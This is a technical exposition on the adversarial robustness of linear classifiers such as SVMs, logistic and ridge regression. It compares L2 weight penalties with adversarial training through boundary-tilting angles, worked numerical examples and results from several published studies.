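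The failure comes from the bias alone, so resetting b to −w·(i + j)/2 fixes it. The boundary then passes through the midpoint between the means, and the result is the nearest-centroid classifier. Logistic regression mostly avoids the problem because its loss curves slightly even at small scores, which is enough to keep the boundary near the midpoint when the classes are balanced. If an SVM's error rises sharply as λ increases, the cause may be a misplaced bias rather than a poor direction.

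### One noisy example

In both versions of their account, Tanay and Griffin attribute tilting to overfitting. They illustrate it with a two-dimensional problem in which all the ordinary data lie on a line and one noisy point lies off it. A boundary can classify the noisy point correctly only by turning sharply. Enough regularisation keeps the point from influencing the boundary.

A numerical example shows how much regularisation is enough. Class +1 has five points at (0.5, 0) and five at (1.5, 0). Class −1 has five points at (−0.5, 0) and five at (−1.5, 0). Class −1 also has one point at (1, 0.1), in the middle of class +1 but slightly above the line through the other points. With a summed hinge loss and a penalty λ‖w‖², the SVM solution has a bias of zero and a first weight of 2 throughout the range below. The second weight is −0.05/λ, down to a limit of −30.

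| λ | w | Deviation angle | Average margin of the ordinary points | Noisy point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (2, −30) | 86° | 0.07 | correct |
| 0.005 | (2, −10) | 79° | 0.20 | wrong |
| 0.05 | (2, −1) | 27° | 0.89 | wrong |
| 0.5 | (2, −0.1) | 3° | 1.00 | wrong |

The deviation angle here is relative to the means of the ordinary points. All four classifiers label the 20 ordinary points correctly, so they cannot be distinguished by clean error on such points. On average, an L2 attacker needs a budget 15 times as large against the last classifier as against the first.

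In the second row (λ = 0.005), the classifier gets the noisy point wrong, but the boundary still deviates by 79°, because the point continues to affect the boundary through the hinge loss even when the penalty is strong enough to prevent the classifier from fitting it. Restoring the boundary takes a penalty 10 to 100 times stronger than the one at which the classifier first misclassifies the point. A training error above zero therefore doesn't prove that the penalty is strong enough.

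### Half-noise images with corrupted examples

Tanay and Griffin tested the mechanism on their images with random noise in the left half and solid black or white in the right half. A linear SVM had no adversarial examples on these images. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise but kept the labels. No classifier can do better than chance on the corrupted images, so the lowest achievable error is 2.5%. They trained one SVM with a soft margin, which allows misclassified training examples but increases the loss for each one, and another with a hard margin, which allows none. A hard margin corresponds to an L2 penalty whose strength approaches zero.

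| | Soft margin | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 2.2% | 0% |
| Deviation angle, as a share of a right angle | 0.032 | 0.97 |
| Deviation angle in degrees | 2.9° | 87.3° |
| Average margin, from the formula | 33.5 | 1.6 |

The average margins follow from the set-up. The two class means differ by 0.95 at each of the 5,000 pixels in the right half, so half the distance between them is 33.6. The soft-margin figure is equivalent to a root-mean-square change of 0.34 per pixel when spread over all 10,000 pixels, and the hard-margin figure to 0.016, or about four of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. Tanay and Griffin describe the resulting perturbations as barely perceptible and without recognisable meaning, like those that fool deep networks, although this classifier is linear.

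The structure of the images explains how the hard-margin SVM could fit noise so easily. A pattern of weights that sums to zero over the right half adds nothing to the score of a clean image, because all the pixels in that half have the same value, but it does change the scores of the corrupted images. The right half allows 4,999 independent patterns like this. With 5,000 training images per class, as in the clean version of the problem, there would be only 500 corrupted images to fit. The SVM can therefore memorise all of them without affecting its labels for clean images, though this reduces its average margin.

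This outcome is consistent with the earlier result that the widest-margin classifier withstands the largest perturbation of every training point. The hard-margin SVM maximises the smallest margin in the training set, which here is that of the corrupted images. Widening that margin moves the boundary much closer to the clean images. Tanay and Griffin compare the effect to what statisticians call data piling, in which a classifier with more dimensions than examples gives many training points nearly the same score.

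The experiment shows that overfitting can produce severe adversarial vulnerability in a linear model and that an L2 penalty can prevent it. However, the artificial problem favours this conclusion because the nearest-centroid classifier is also the most accurate one here, so a stronger penalty doesn't reduce accuracy (apart from the trouble with the bias). On real images, the nearest-centroid classifier is usually not the most accurate.

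### The sweep on 3s and 7s

Tanay and Griffin trained linear SVMs to separate MNIST 3s from 7s using raw pixels and seven values of C, from 10⁻⁵ to 10. As C rose, the penalty λ = 1/(2C), defined for a summed loss, fell from 50,000 to 0.05. The deviation angle rose almost linearly with log₁₀ C, from 4° (0.048 of a right angle) to 83° (0.92). By the average-margin formula, the boundary was about one eighth as far from the data with the weakest penalty as with the strongest.

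The clean test error was lowest at C = 0.01, or λ = 50. At the three largest values of C, the training error approached zero and the test error rose again, the usual sign of overfitting. If the angle had risen exactly linearly, the most accurate classifier would have deviated by about 44° and kept about 72% of the maximum average margin. By this measure, it was therefore much more robust than an almost unpenalised classifier, but less robust than a more strongly penalised one.

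Tanay and Griffin also checked which directions the boundary tilted in. They removed the nearest-centroid direction from the data, ranked the 783 remaining directions by variance and divided them into 27 groups of 29. For C between 0.0001 and 0.01, the part of w outside the nearest-centroid direction lay mainly in groups with high variance. At C = 0.01, the size of w in each group closely followed the spread of the data in that group. From C = 0.1 upwards, this part of w moved towards groups with low variance, and the weights began to look like random noise.

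The SVM never put weight on the last five groups, in which the images do not vary at all. A tilt in those directions would not reduce accuracy, but training an SVM does not produce one. Hastie and colleagues write the solution w as a weighted sum of the training examples in which the two classes have equal and opposite total weight, so any feature that is the same in every example cancels out. The leftover weights on constant pixels come from gradient descent with a random start, whereas the tilting in this experiment comes from fitting small but real variation in the training set.

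In 2018, Tanay and Griffin extended the sweep to all 45 pairs of digits, with 3,000 training images per class and 81 values of λ from 0.1 to 10⁷, for a total of 3,645 classifiers. Training error was lowest for weak penalties, the average margin was highest for strong ones, and test error was lowest in between. How far the boundary tilted depended on the pair. Tanay and Griffin contrast 7s and 9s, which are hard to separate, with 0s and 1s, which are easy. With an easy pair, a weakly penalised classifier has few errors to correct, so there is less reason for the boundary to turn.

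Both sweeps measure robustness by the angle and the average margin, not by adversarial error at a fixed budget. Their results also apply only to penalties on raw pixel values, since Tanay and Griffin found that normalising or whitening the pixels first brought back severe tilting even at the most accurate setting of C.

### Three types of adversarial example

The sweep suggested that adversarial examples for linear classifiers have more than one cause. Tanay and Griffin sorted them by comparing a classifier with two reference classifiers. One is the nearest-centroid classifier, which has a deviation angle of zero. The other, which they call the label boundary, has the smallest deviation angle of all the classifiers with the lowest achievable error. The optimal classifiers, which have the smallest possible angle for their error rate, form a curve between these two.

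| Type | Which classifiers have them | C in the 3s and 7s sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The nearest-centroid classifier | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | Classifiers that deviate no further than the label boundary | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² |
| 2 | Classifiers that deviate further than the label boundary | 10⁻¹ to 10 |

When a classifier has type 2 examples, by definition another linear classifier has a smaller deviation angle and is at least as accurate, so a suitable penalty can remove them without raising the clean error. Removing type 1 examples does raise the clean error. On 3s and 7s, the classifier makes fewer mistakes when its boundary turns part of the way from the nearest-centroid direction, and a penalty strong enough to turn it back also brings the mistakes back. Type 0 examples remain however strong the penalty is. Tanay and Griffin attribute types 0 and 1 to the limited expressiveness of linear models and type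 2 to overfitting.

The boundary between types 1 and 2 depends on the label boundary, which nobody can locate exactly from a finite sample. Choosing the λ with the lowest test error only approximates it. The test error is often nearly flat around its minimum, while the deviation angle keeps changing, as it did across the whole MNIST sweep. Two penalties with almost the same test error can therefore give noticeably different average margins.

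The scheme also measures vulnerability by the deviation angle, which can mislead when each class varies more in some directions than in others. Consider two balanced normal classes with means (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In both, the first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 0.1. The nearest-centroid classifier weights the features equally, and a classifier that uses only the second feature deviates from it by 45°.

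| L2 budget | Adversarial error, nearest centroid | Adversarial error, second feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 26% | almost 0 |
| 1.0 | 38% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 44% | 98% |

The nearest-centroid classifier has the larger average margin, 1.41 against 1.00, but its margins vary so much that many examples lie close to the boundary or beyond it. The tilted classifier has the lower adversarial error at every budget up to about 0.9, so a large average margin alone does not mean that few attacks succeed. Its boundary has turned towards a direction of low variance because that direction carries reliable information about the class. A very strong penalty would turn the boundary back and raise the adversarial error at small budgets. Such cases would be type 1 examples in Tanay and Griffin's classification.

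### The class means set a ceiling

Because cos θ is at most 1, the average margin of a linear classifier on balanced classes cannot exceed ½‖j − i‖, half the distance between the class means. This limit depends only on the data, so it holds for every λ and training method. If an L2 attacker's budget exceeds this limit, the average margin under attack is negative, so some attacks must succeed against any linear classifier.

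*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* reached nearly the same limit a year before Tanay and Griffin, without reference to the angle. For balanced classes, a linear classifier with no bias and data within a distance M of the origin, the theorem is

average distance to the boundary ≤ ½‖j − i‖ + 2M·(error rate)

The second term appears because this average counts every distance as positive, whereas the average margin counts the distances of misclassified examples as negative. The two averages therefore differ by twice the total distance of the misclassified examples, divided by the number of examples. No distance exceeds M, so the difference is at most 2M times the error rate. Replacing the first term with ½‖j − i‖cos θ, from the average-margin formula, gives a tighter bound when the classifier's angle is known.

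The same paper gives an example in which L2 regularisation cannot help. The inputs are small square images that contain a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny constant a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier cannot use the line's orientation, because the lines average out to the same grey in both classes, but it can separate the classes perfectly by brightness. This gives the nearest-centroid classifier, for which the average distance from the images to the boundary is a√n, where n is the number of pixels. The paper proves that no other error-free linear classifier has a larger average distance.

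For 5×5 images and a = 0.02, the distance to the boundary is 0.1, whereas changing a vertical line into a horizontal one takes a perturbation of about 2.8. The classifier makes no errors, does not overfit and has a deviation angle of zero, but an attacker can fool it with a slight change in brightness. Tanay and Griffin call the resulting images type 0 adversarial examples. A quadratic classifier can use the line's orientation. For 2×2 images, the paper gives one with an average distance to the boundary of 0.71 for any value of a, compared with 0.1 for the linear classifier when a = 0.05.

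Measurements on real images, each scaled to length 1, show how much the upper limit allows. The researchers chose the regularisation of their SVMs by cross-validation, which tests each setting on data held out from training.

| | MNIST 4s and 5s | CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and cars |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of linear SVM | 7.0% | 21.3% |
| Average distance to its boundary | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Half the distance between class means | 0.14 | 0.06 |
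| Average distance to nearest image of the other class | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Average distance for the most robust non-linear SVM | 0.32 | 0.06 |

On the digits, the linear SVM used a little over half of the available margin. A stronger penalty could have raised its average margin to 0.14 at most, and probably at some cost in accuracy. A boundary halfway between each digit and the nearest digit of the other class would give 0.36, which is out of reach for any linear classifier. The best non-linear SVM came close to that, with a test error of 0.5%. (The distances for non-linear models are estimates from a search that may miss the smallest perturbation, so the true values could be lower.)

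For the photographs, the ceiling for linear classifiers was only 0.06, and none of the non-linear SVMs exceeded it, although the most accurate of them reduced the test error to 13.1%. Greater flexibility removes the limit that the class means impose, but it does not guarantee much robustness. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that small perturbations can fool any classifier, linear or not, if a sufficiently smooth process generates the data from a large number of random variables.

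## An L2 penalty compared with training against an attacker

Adversarial training fits the classifier to inputs that an attacker has already altered in the most damaging way the attack budget allows, whereas an L2 penalty does not model an attacker. Finding those inputs requires an approximate search in deep networks, but a linear classifier has an exact formula for them, so the two methods can be compared term by term.

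### The worst-case loss

Write m for the score margin y(w·x + b). An L2 attacker with budget ε can lower it by at most ε‖w‖, by moving straight towards the boundary. The hinge loss and the logistic loss never rise as the score margin grows, so the lowest score margin within reach gives the highest loss:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of f(y(w·(x + δ) + b)) = f(m − ε‖w‖)

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove the same for any attacker's norm, with the dual norm of w in place of ‖w‖. The two training objectives are therefore

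adversarial training: Σ f(mᵢ − ε‖w‖)

L2 penalty: Σ f(mᵢ) + λ‖w‖²

The L2 penalty and adversarial training both discourage long weight vectors, but the effect of adversarial training depends on the example because it acts inside the loss. If w grows slightly longer while the score margin m stays the same, an example's logistic loss rises at a rate of ε/(1 + e^(m − ε‖w‖)). That rate is 0.88ε when the attacked score margin, m − ε‖w‖, is −2, 0.12ε when it is 2 and 0.007ε when it is 5. Examples that stay confidently correct under attack therefore do almost nothing to limit ‖w‖, whereas the L2 penalty rises at a rate of 2λ‖w‖ however well the classifier fits the data. Goodfellow and colleagues had this difference in mind when they called weight decay the more pessimistic method.

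With the hinge loss, an example with score margin m adds 1 − m + ε‖w‖ to the total loss if its attacked margin, m − ε‖w‖, is below 1, and nothing otherwise. If k examples have attacked margins below 1, adversarial training minimises the sum of 1 − m over those examples plus a penalty of kε‖w‖. The strength of this penalty changes during training because k changes as attacked margins cross 1.

### Scaling against shifting

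Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, described the difference geometrically. With d for an example's margin, the score margin is ‖w‖d, and the two losses become

L2 penalty: f(‖w‖d), with λ limiting ‖w‖

adversarial training: f(‖w‖(d − ε))

The L2 penalty rescales the loss, and a strong penalty makes every example count by doing so. Adversarial training instead moves every example a distance ε towards the boundary, or past it if the example's distance d from the boundary is smaller than ε. With ‖w‖ = 10, a shift of 0.9 raises the logistic loss of an example at d = 1 from almost zero to 0.31, and a shift of 1.5 raises it to 5.0.

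Galloway and colleagues considered weight decay sounder than adversarial training. A strong penalty makes the classifier underfit but causes no instability, whereas adversarial training with a large ε pushes nearly all the data onto the wrong side of the decision boundary. They also warned that a classifier trained this way might become more likely to give wrong answers than right ones.

The exact minimum does not support that last warning, at least for balanced classes. Both losses are convex, so they lie on or above their tangent at zero, α − βm, with the same constants as in the strong-penalty limit. Averaging over the training set and using the average-margin formula gives

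average worst-case loss ≥ α − β‖w‖(½‖j − i‖cos θ − ε)

Setting w = 0 already achieves a loss of α. Another weight vector can do better only if its average margin, ½‖j − i‖cos θ, exceeds ε, so the minimum cannot be a classifier that systematically chooses the wrong class. If ε is at least half the distance between the class means, no direction qualifies and the minimum is w = 0. As ε approaches that limit from below, cos θ has to approach 1, so strong adversarial training turns the boundary to the nearest-centroid direction, just as a strong L2 penalty does. Adversarial training then reaches w = 0 at a finite ε, whereas under an L2 penalty w only approaches zero as the penalty grows. Galloway and colleagues found that one run with a large ε left weights resembling noise, which is consistent with a minimum at w = 0. They were right that ε needs an upper limit, but above it the classifier fails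 to distinguish the classes rather than systematically choosing the wrong one.

### The attack that a penalised SVM withstands

A penalised SVM also solves an attack problem of its own. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, considered an attacker who moves the training points by δ₁, …, δₙ, with a limit c on the total distance. They proved that if the training data are not separable, the following two problems have the same solutions:

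minimise over w and b: max over Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c of Σ hinge(yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b))

minimise over w and b: Σ hinge(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + c‖w‖

The hinge loss rises by at most 1 when the score margin falls by 1, so an attacker who moves the points by a total of c adds at most c‖w‖ to the summed loss. The attacker can add exactly that much by moving a single misclassified point by c, because the hinge loss is linear there. If the data are not separable, every choice of w and b misclassifies at least one point. The theorem therefore also holds for an attacker who may move only one point.

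The equivalence fails on separable data. If some separating boundary lies further than c from every training point, lengthening w reduces the worst-case loss to zero, but the penalty c‖w‖ keeps growing. The penalised loss is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This restriction is serious because data with more features than examples are usually separable.

The theorem also uses ‖w‖ rather than ‖w‖². Xu and colleagues note that the usual squared penalty gives the same solutions with a different coefficient. Matching the gradients of the two penalties at the minimum gives c = 2λ‖w‖, so the budget c that corresponds to a given λ depends on the trained weights and is unknown before training.

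The theorem's main limitation for adversarial robustness is that all the training points share one budget. With 6,000 images and c = 60, the attacker can move one image by 60 or every image by 0.01, whereas the adversarial error allows the attacker to move every input by the full ε. Xu and colleagues thought it too conservative to assume that stronger attacker, since this can require a penalty coefficient up to n times as large. They used their theorem mainly to explain why SVMs do well on ordinary test data, which they treated as a disturbed copy of the training data. They also pointed to earlier evidence that penalised classifiers often beat classifiers trained against per-point attacks when the disturbance is neutral noise. The theorem is therefore good evidence of robustness to noise but guarantees little against an attacker who can alter every input.

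### When a weaker penalty is safer

For separable data, theory also links the two methods in a different way when the penalty is weak. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) cites the known result that penalised logistic regression approaches the widest-margin classifier as λ goes to zero. As λ shrinks, w grows very long, and the logistic loss of a correctly classified example gets close to e^(−‖w‖d). The example with the smallest margin then dominates the total loss, so training makes that margin as large as possible.

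Training against an L2 attacker gives the same boundary as training with almost no L2 penalty, provided ε is below the largest value that the smallest margin can take. Both methods find the boundary that maximises the smallest margin, because subtracting ε from every margin doesn't change which boundary that is. No attack of size up to ε then succeeds on the training set. Strengthening the penalty turns the boundary away from this solution, which may allow such attacks to succeed on some of the points.

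A small example shows both sides of this. Nine positive points lie at (4, 0) and one at (0, 1), and the ten negative points are their mirror images through the origin. With a summed hinge loss and a penalty λ‖w‖², the SVM solution has a bias of zero and

w₁ = the smaller of 1/4 and 36/λ

w₂ = the smaller of 1 and 1/λ

| Penalty | Margin of the nine | Margin of the tenth | Average margin | Adversarial error at ε = 0.5 | Adversarial error at ε = 2 |
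|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ ≤ 1 (widest margin) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0% | 100% |
| λ = 4 | 2.83 | 0.71 | 2.62 | 0% | 10% |
| λ = 15 | 3.86 | 0.26 | 3.50 | 10% | 10% |
| λ ≥ 144 (nearest centroid) | 4.00 | 0.03 | 3.60 | 10% | 10% |

All four classifiers label every unaltered point correctly. At ε = 0.5, the widest-margin classifier withstands every attack, while the nearest-centroid classifier misclassifies the tenth point of each class. At ε = 2, the widest-margin classifier misclassifies every point, while the nearest-centroid classifier still misclassifies only the tenth point of each class. A stronger penalty is therefore safer against large perturbations but less safe against small ones. Intermediate penalties do best in this case, since any λ between about 2.3 and 6.9 matches the better of these two classifiers at each value of ε. Adversarial training with the hinge loss and ε =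 2 gives almost the same boundary as λ = 15.

In the first row, all the points lie at the same distance from the boundary. This is an example of data piling, which the statistician J. S. Marron and colleagues described. In two dimensions, it happens to every point only if the data are specially arranged. With more features than examples, it is nearly always possible, because some w then solves yᵢ(w·xᵢ) = 1 for every i. Such a w has to fit the peculiarities of each training example, as the hard-margin SVM did on the half-noise images. The guarantee at small budgets applies only to the training points, and new inputs may lie much closer to the boundary.

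### Ridge regression under attack

Theory about new inputs is most complete for linear regression, which predicts a number w·x instead of a class. For one example, the squared error under an L2 attack is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖)² = (y − w·x)² + 2ε‖w‖·|y − w·x| + ε²‖w‖²

The last term is an ordinary L2 penalty. The middle term is a penalty too, but it vanishes as the prediction becomes exact.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the solutions of adversarial training with those of ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty. When there are more features than examples, many weight vectors usually fit the training data exactly. Ridge regression approaches the shortest of them as λ goes to zero but doesn't reach it at any positive λ. Adversarial training gives exactly that vector for every ε up to a positive threshold. A single training example with y = 1 and ‖x‖ = 1 shows why. The solution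 has the form w = ax, and adversarial training minimises |1 − a| + ε|a|. The minimum is at a = 1 when ε is below 1 and at a = 0 when ε is above 1, whereas ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ). In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error of adversarial training dropped abruptly at the predicted threshold, while that of ridge regression declined gradually.

Adversarial training returns w = 0 once the attack budget ε reaches ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖/Σ|yᵢ|. With labels of ±1 and balanced classes, this is half the distance between the class means, the same limit as for the classification losses. Between the two extremes, the two methods give similar results. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the coefficients changed in very similar ways as the penalty λ or the budget ε increased.

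*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, July 2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, on Gaussian inputs with many features. In this setting, up to constants that do not depend on the dimension, adversarial least squares behaves like ordinary least squares with a learning rate and an L2 penalty that both adapt during training. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression.

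The averaged loss shows where the adaptive penalty comes from. Suppose that the prediction errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation r, and let κ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The average worst-case loss is

r² + 2κεr‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖²

Setting its gradient to zero gives the same condition as minimising r² + λ‖w‖² with

λ = (ε² + κεr/‖w‖) / (1 + κε‖w‖/r)

With ε = 0.1, the equivalent λ is 0.083 when the typical prediction error r equals ‖w‖ and 0.010 when r is a tenth of ‖w‖, so the penalty weakens as the fit improves. Sabelli likewise identifies the ratio of ‖w‖ to r as the quantity that governs training. If the outputs contain no noise, the true weights remain optimal under adversarial training for any ε below some threshold, while a fixed positive λ would always shrink them. For this kind of data, some λ reproduces the result of adversarial training, but finding it requires knowing how well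 the trained model will fit.

### Does the penalty help when there is no noise?

Overfitting usually means fitting noise, so noise-free data might seem to need no penalty. Donhauser and colleagues showed that a penalty can still help under attack. They assumed independent normal features of variance 1, outputs equal to w⋆·x with ‖w⋆‖ = 1, and numbers of features and examples that grow in a fixed ratio. The attacks were consistent, so they left the true output unchanged. Let P be the error of w in the direction of w⋆, and O the length of its perpendicular part. The expected squared error under attack is

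P² + (1 + ε²)O² + ε√(8/π)·O·√(P² + O²)

Without an attack, P and O count equally, and the best λ is close to zero. An attack makes O count more. Increasing λ reduces O faster than it increases P, so the best λ is above zero. The asymptotic formulas give these values for two features per example and ε = 0.4, with λ defined for an averaged loss.

| λ | P² | O² | Clean squared error | Squared error under attack | Angle between w and w⋆ |
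|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 45.0° |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 45.5° |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 47.7° |

The improvement is small, and the last column shows that it comes entirely from shortening w, whose direction becomes slightly worse. With eight features per example, the error under attack at λ → 0 is 1.09, worse than the 1.00 from always predicting zero, and the best λ improves on 1.00 by less than 1%. Shorter weights help in regression because they reduce the shift ε‖w‖ while the target stays fixed. Shortening w does not help a classifier, because rescaling w does not move its boundary. The regression result is therefore poor evidence that an L2 penalty makes linear classifiers robust.

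*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression (2026)* examines whether some other method could fit the training data exactly and still be robust, a broader question that earlier theory had left open.

Donhauser and colleagues also studied classification, but there they added the L2 penalty to adversarial training. They trained logistic regression against L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.1, on 1,000 examples with 8,000 features. A single feature determined every label, without noise. Once λ was small enough for the classifier to withstand every attack on the training set, reducing it much further substantially raised both the clean and the adversarial error on new data.

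Their explanation resembles the ten-point example. A strong penalty favours a large average margin, while a weak one favours making the smallest margin as large as possible. The true rule has a large average margin but a small smallest margin, because some inputs always fall near the true boundary, so forcing every training example away from the boundary moves the model away from the true rule. Donhauser and colleagues confirmed this by flipping some of the training labels. Without a penalty, a moderate number of wrong labels lowered the adversarial error, because training could no longer reach the widest-margin solution. Choosing the best λ lowered the error even more. The experiment shows that an L2 penalty can improve adversarial training, but not that the penalty would be enough alone.

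### Exact error rates for linear classifiers

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, derived exact error rates for classifiers trained with an L2 penalty, with or without an attacker. They assumed Gaussian inputs, labels from a true linear rule with optional noise, and numbers of examples and features that grow in a fixed ratio. The simplest case has independent features of variance 1, no label noise and an L2 attacker. If φ is the angle between the learned and the true weights, their formulas reduce to

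clean error = φ/π

adversarial error = 1 − 2·P(z₁ > 0 and z₂ > ε)

where z₁ and z₂ are standard normal variables with correlation cos φ. Vilucchio and colleagues add the error under consistent attacks. In this case it equals the ordinary adversarial error at the smaller budget ε·sin φ. At ε = 0.5, the three error rates are as follows.

| cos φ | Clean error | Error under consistent attacks | Adversarial error |
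|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 29.5% | 46.9% | 51.4% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 24.5% | 40.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 38.3% |

The errors in every column fall as the angle between the learned and true weights shrinks, and λ affects the errors only through this angle. On such data, the λ that gives the lowest clean error therefore also gives the lowest adversarial error at every budget. No λ can bring the adversarial error at ε = 0.5 below 38.3%, because that share of inputs lies within 0.5 of the true boundary. Vilucchio and colleagues computed curves in which all the errors fall as examples are added, and the error under consistent attacks falls faster than the ordinary adversarial error. For the weights, they use equations from related work on robust training under general norms, a subject that *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training (2024)* also addresses.

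Training against an attacker does little better on these data. Tanner and colleagues proved that when all features are of one type, the effect of such training on both the clean and the adversarial error shrinks at least as fast as 1/α, where α is the number of examples per feature, so with plenty of data it gives nearly the same error rates as ordinary training.

The two methods give different results when some features are more robust than others. Tanner and colleagues studied two blocks of features, one with higher variance than the other. The high-variance features are more robust because a perturbation of a given size matters less to them. Shifting protection during training towards the low-variance block raised the clean error but reduced the number of correctly classified inputs that the attacker could turn into errors. When the attacker's budget at test time is small enough, the second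 effect is larger and the adversarial error falls. In that case, the λ with the lowest clean error is not necessarily the most robust choice.

Tanner and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training is just an L2 penalty in another form. They chose the λ that minimised clean error for each training budget, but that error still depended on the budget. For small budgets, they approximated adversarial training by the ordinary loss plus penalties proportional to ‖w‖ and ‖w‖². If the coefficients were fixed and all features were protected equally, these penalties would produce the same family of boundaries as an L2 penalty alone, by the argument that links c and λ in the SVM theorem. The approximation therefore cannot explain the remaining difference unless its coefficients vary, which they do because they depend on the margins of the individual training examples that an attack can push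 across the boundary. A large training budget may also regularise the classifier more than is ideal for clean accuracy, and no positive λ can undo that.

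## When the penalty guards the wrong distance

An L2 penalty on the weights on raw pixels limits ‖w‖₂, which also determines how far an L2 attacker can move the score. Rescaling the inputs before training can easily break this match, because it changes how heavily the penalty falls on each weight. The match also fails when the attacker is limited by a different norm, because a different property of w then determines how far the score can move.

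### Dividing each input by its standard deviation

Practitioners often standardise their data, which means subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation s_j. Subtracting the mean affects only the bias, but the division changes the penalty. Let v_j be the weight on the standardised input. Its contribution to the score is

v_j·(x_j/s_j) = (v_j/s_j)·x_j

The weight in the original units is therefore w_j = v_j/s_j, so v_j = s_j w_j and

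λ Σ v_j² = λ Σ s_j² w_j²

Suppose a pixel near the centre of an image has a standard deviation of 0.4 and one near the edge has a standard deviation of 0.004. A weight of 10 in the original units adds 16λ to the penalty on the centre pixel but only 0.0016λ on the edge pixel. The two weights are equally useful to an attacker who changes the original pixels.

In Bayesian terms, a Gaussian prior with variance σ² on every v_j is a Gaussian prior with variance σ²/s_j² on w_j. With σ = 1, the prior standard deviation is 2.5 for the centre pixel's weight and 250 for the edge pixel's weight. Under this prior, the two pixels' contributions to the score have the same typical size, although the edge pixel hardly varies.

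A training set of two points shows the effect on the boundary. Class +1 has a point at (0.4, 0.004) and class −1 has one at (−0.4, −0.004), so the standard deviations are again 0.4 and 0.004. Training on the raw pixels with an L2 penalty gives weights in the ratio 100:1, and each point is 0.40 from the boundary. Standardising moves the points to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the classifier weights the two inputs equally, which is a ratio of 1:100 in the original units. Each point is then 0.008 from the boundary, about two of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image, and the deviation angle is 89°.

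A larger λ does not change this result, because the two standardised weights stay equal whatever their size. More generally, a very strong penalty on standardised inputs still gives a nearest-centroid classifier, but with distance measured in standardised units. In the original units, the weight on feature j is proportional to the difference between the class means for that feature, divided by s_j².

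Standardising makes sense when inputs have different units, such as an age in years and an income in dollars, because the raw L2 distance then means little. The penalty Σ s_j² w_j² is exactly right for an attacker whose budget limits √Σ(δ_j/s_j)², so that each input can change in proportion to its natural variation. It is unsuitable when the attacker can change a nearly constant input as easily as any other, as with pixels.

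### Normalised and whitened digits

Tanay and Griffin tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s in 2016. They preprocessed the images in two standard ways. Pixelwise normalisation rescales each pixel separately, while PCA whitening rotates the data into uncorrelated directions and then rescales each direction to a variance of 1. They trained a linear SVM on each version with the C that gave the best performance, then converted the weights back to pixel units.

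| Preprocessing | Test error | Deviation angle, as a share of a right angle |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelwise normalisation | 1.2% | 0.95 |
| PCA whitening | 1.5% | 1.00 |

Both methods slightly improved accuracy. Yet even the weakest penalty on raw pixels produced a deviation of only 0.92. At a deviation of 0.95, the average margin is about 8% of its maximum. After normalisation, a few pixels at the edge of the image dominated the weights, so an attacker could change the predicted class without altering the digit.

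Whitening had a more extreme effect. Some directions should have had no variance, but rounding errors gave them a tiny amount, which rescaling enlarged to 1. Pixels in the top right corner then dominated the weights, and the distance from an image to its adversarial version was of the order of 10⁻¹⁸. One brightness step in an 8-bit image is about 10¹⁵ times larger. Tanay and Griffin noted that random changes would also disrupt this classifier, although it did very well on normal data. The 10⁻¹⁸ figure therefore mainly reflects a numerical fault. They said that setting a minimum variance for rescaling could avoid it. The result for pixelwise normalisation is better evidence of the general problem.

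A smooth version of this remedy shows why it works. Dividing each input by √(s_j² + τ²) instead of s_j turns the penalty into

λ Σ s_j² w_j² + λτ² Σ w_j²

The second term is an ordinary L2 penalty in the original units. In the two-pixel example, τ = 0.04 raises the distance to the boundary from 0.008 to 0.29.

Full whitening can even stop λ from affecting the boundary. Suppose that the classifier minimises the average squared error between its score and the label, plus μ‖w‖², on balanced classes. Let S be the covariance matrix of the inputs and h half the difference between the class means. The solution is

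w = (S + μI)⁻¹h

On raw pixels, μ raises every variance by the same amount, which matters most in the directions that vary least. After whitening, S is the identity matrix I, so w = h/(1 + μ). The penalty then changes only the length of w, and no value of μ moves the boundary. This holds exactly only for the squared error. With the hinge or logistic loss, the penalty can still turn the boundary, but as the penalty becomes very strong, the direction of w approaches that of h in the whitened units.

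### The data's distances and the attacker's

So far, the mismatch has come from preprocessing, but it can also come from the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied two normally distributed classes with means h and −h and the same covariance matrix S. The maximum-likelihood classifier has weights S⁻¹h, the same direction that whitening produces with the squared error. It assigns each input to the class whose mean is closer in Mahalanobis distance, which for uncorrelated features is √Σ(Δ_j/s_j)², where Δ_j is the difference in feature j. The attacker is limited by ordinary L2 distance. A step along a low-variance direction can therefore be small in L2 distance but large in Mahalanobis distance.

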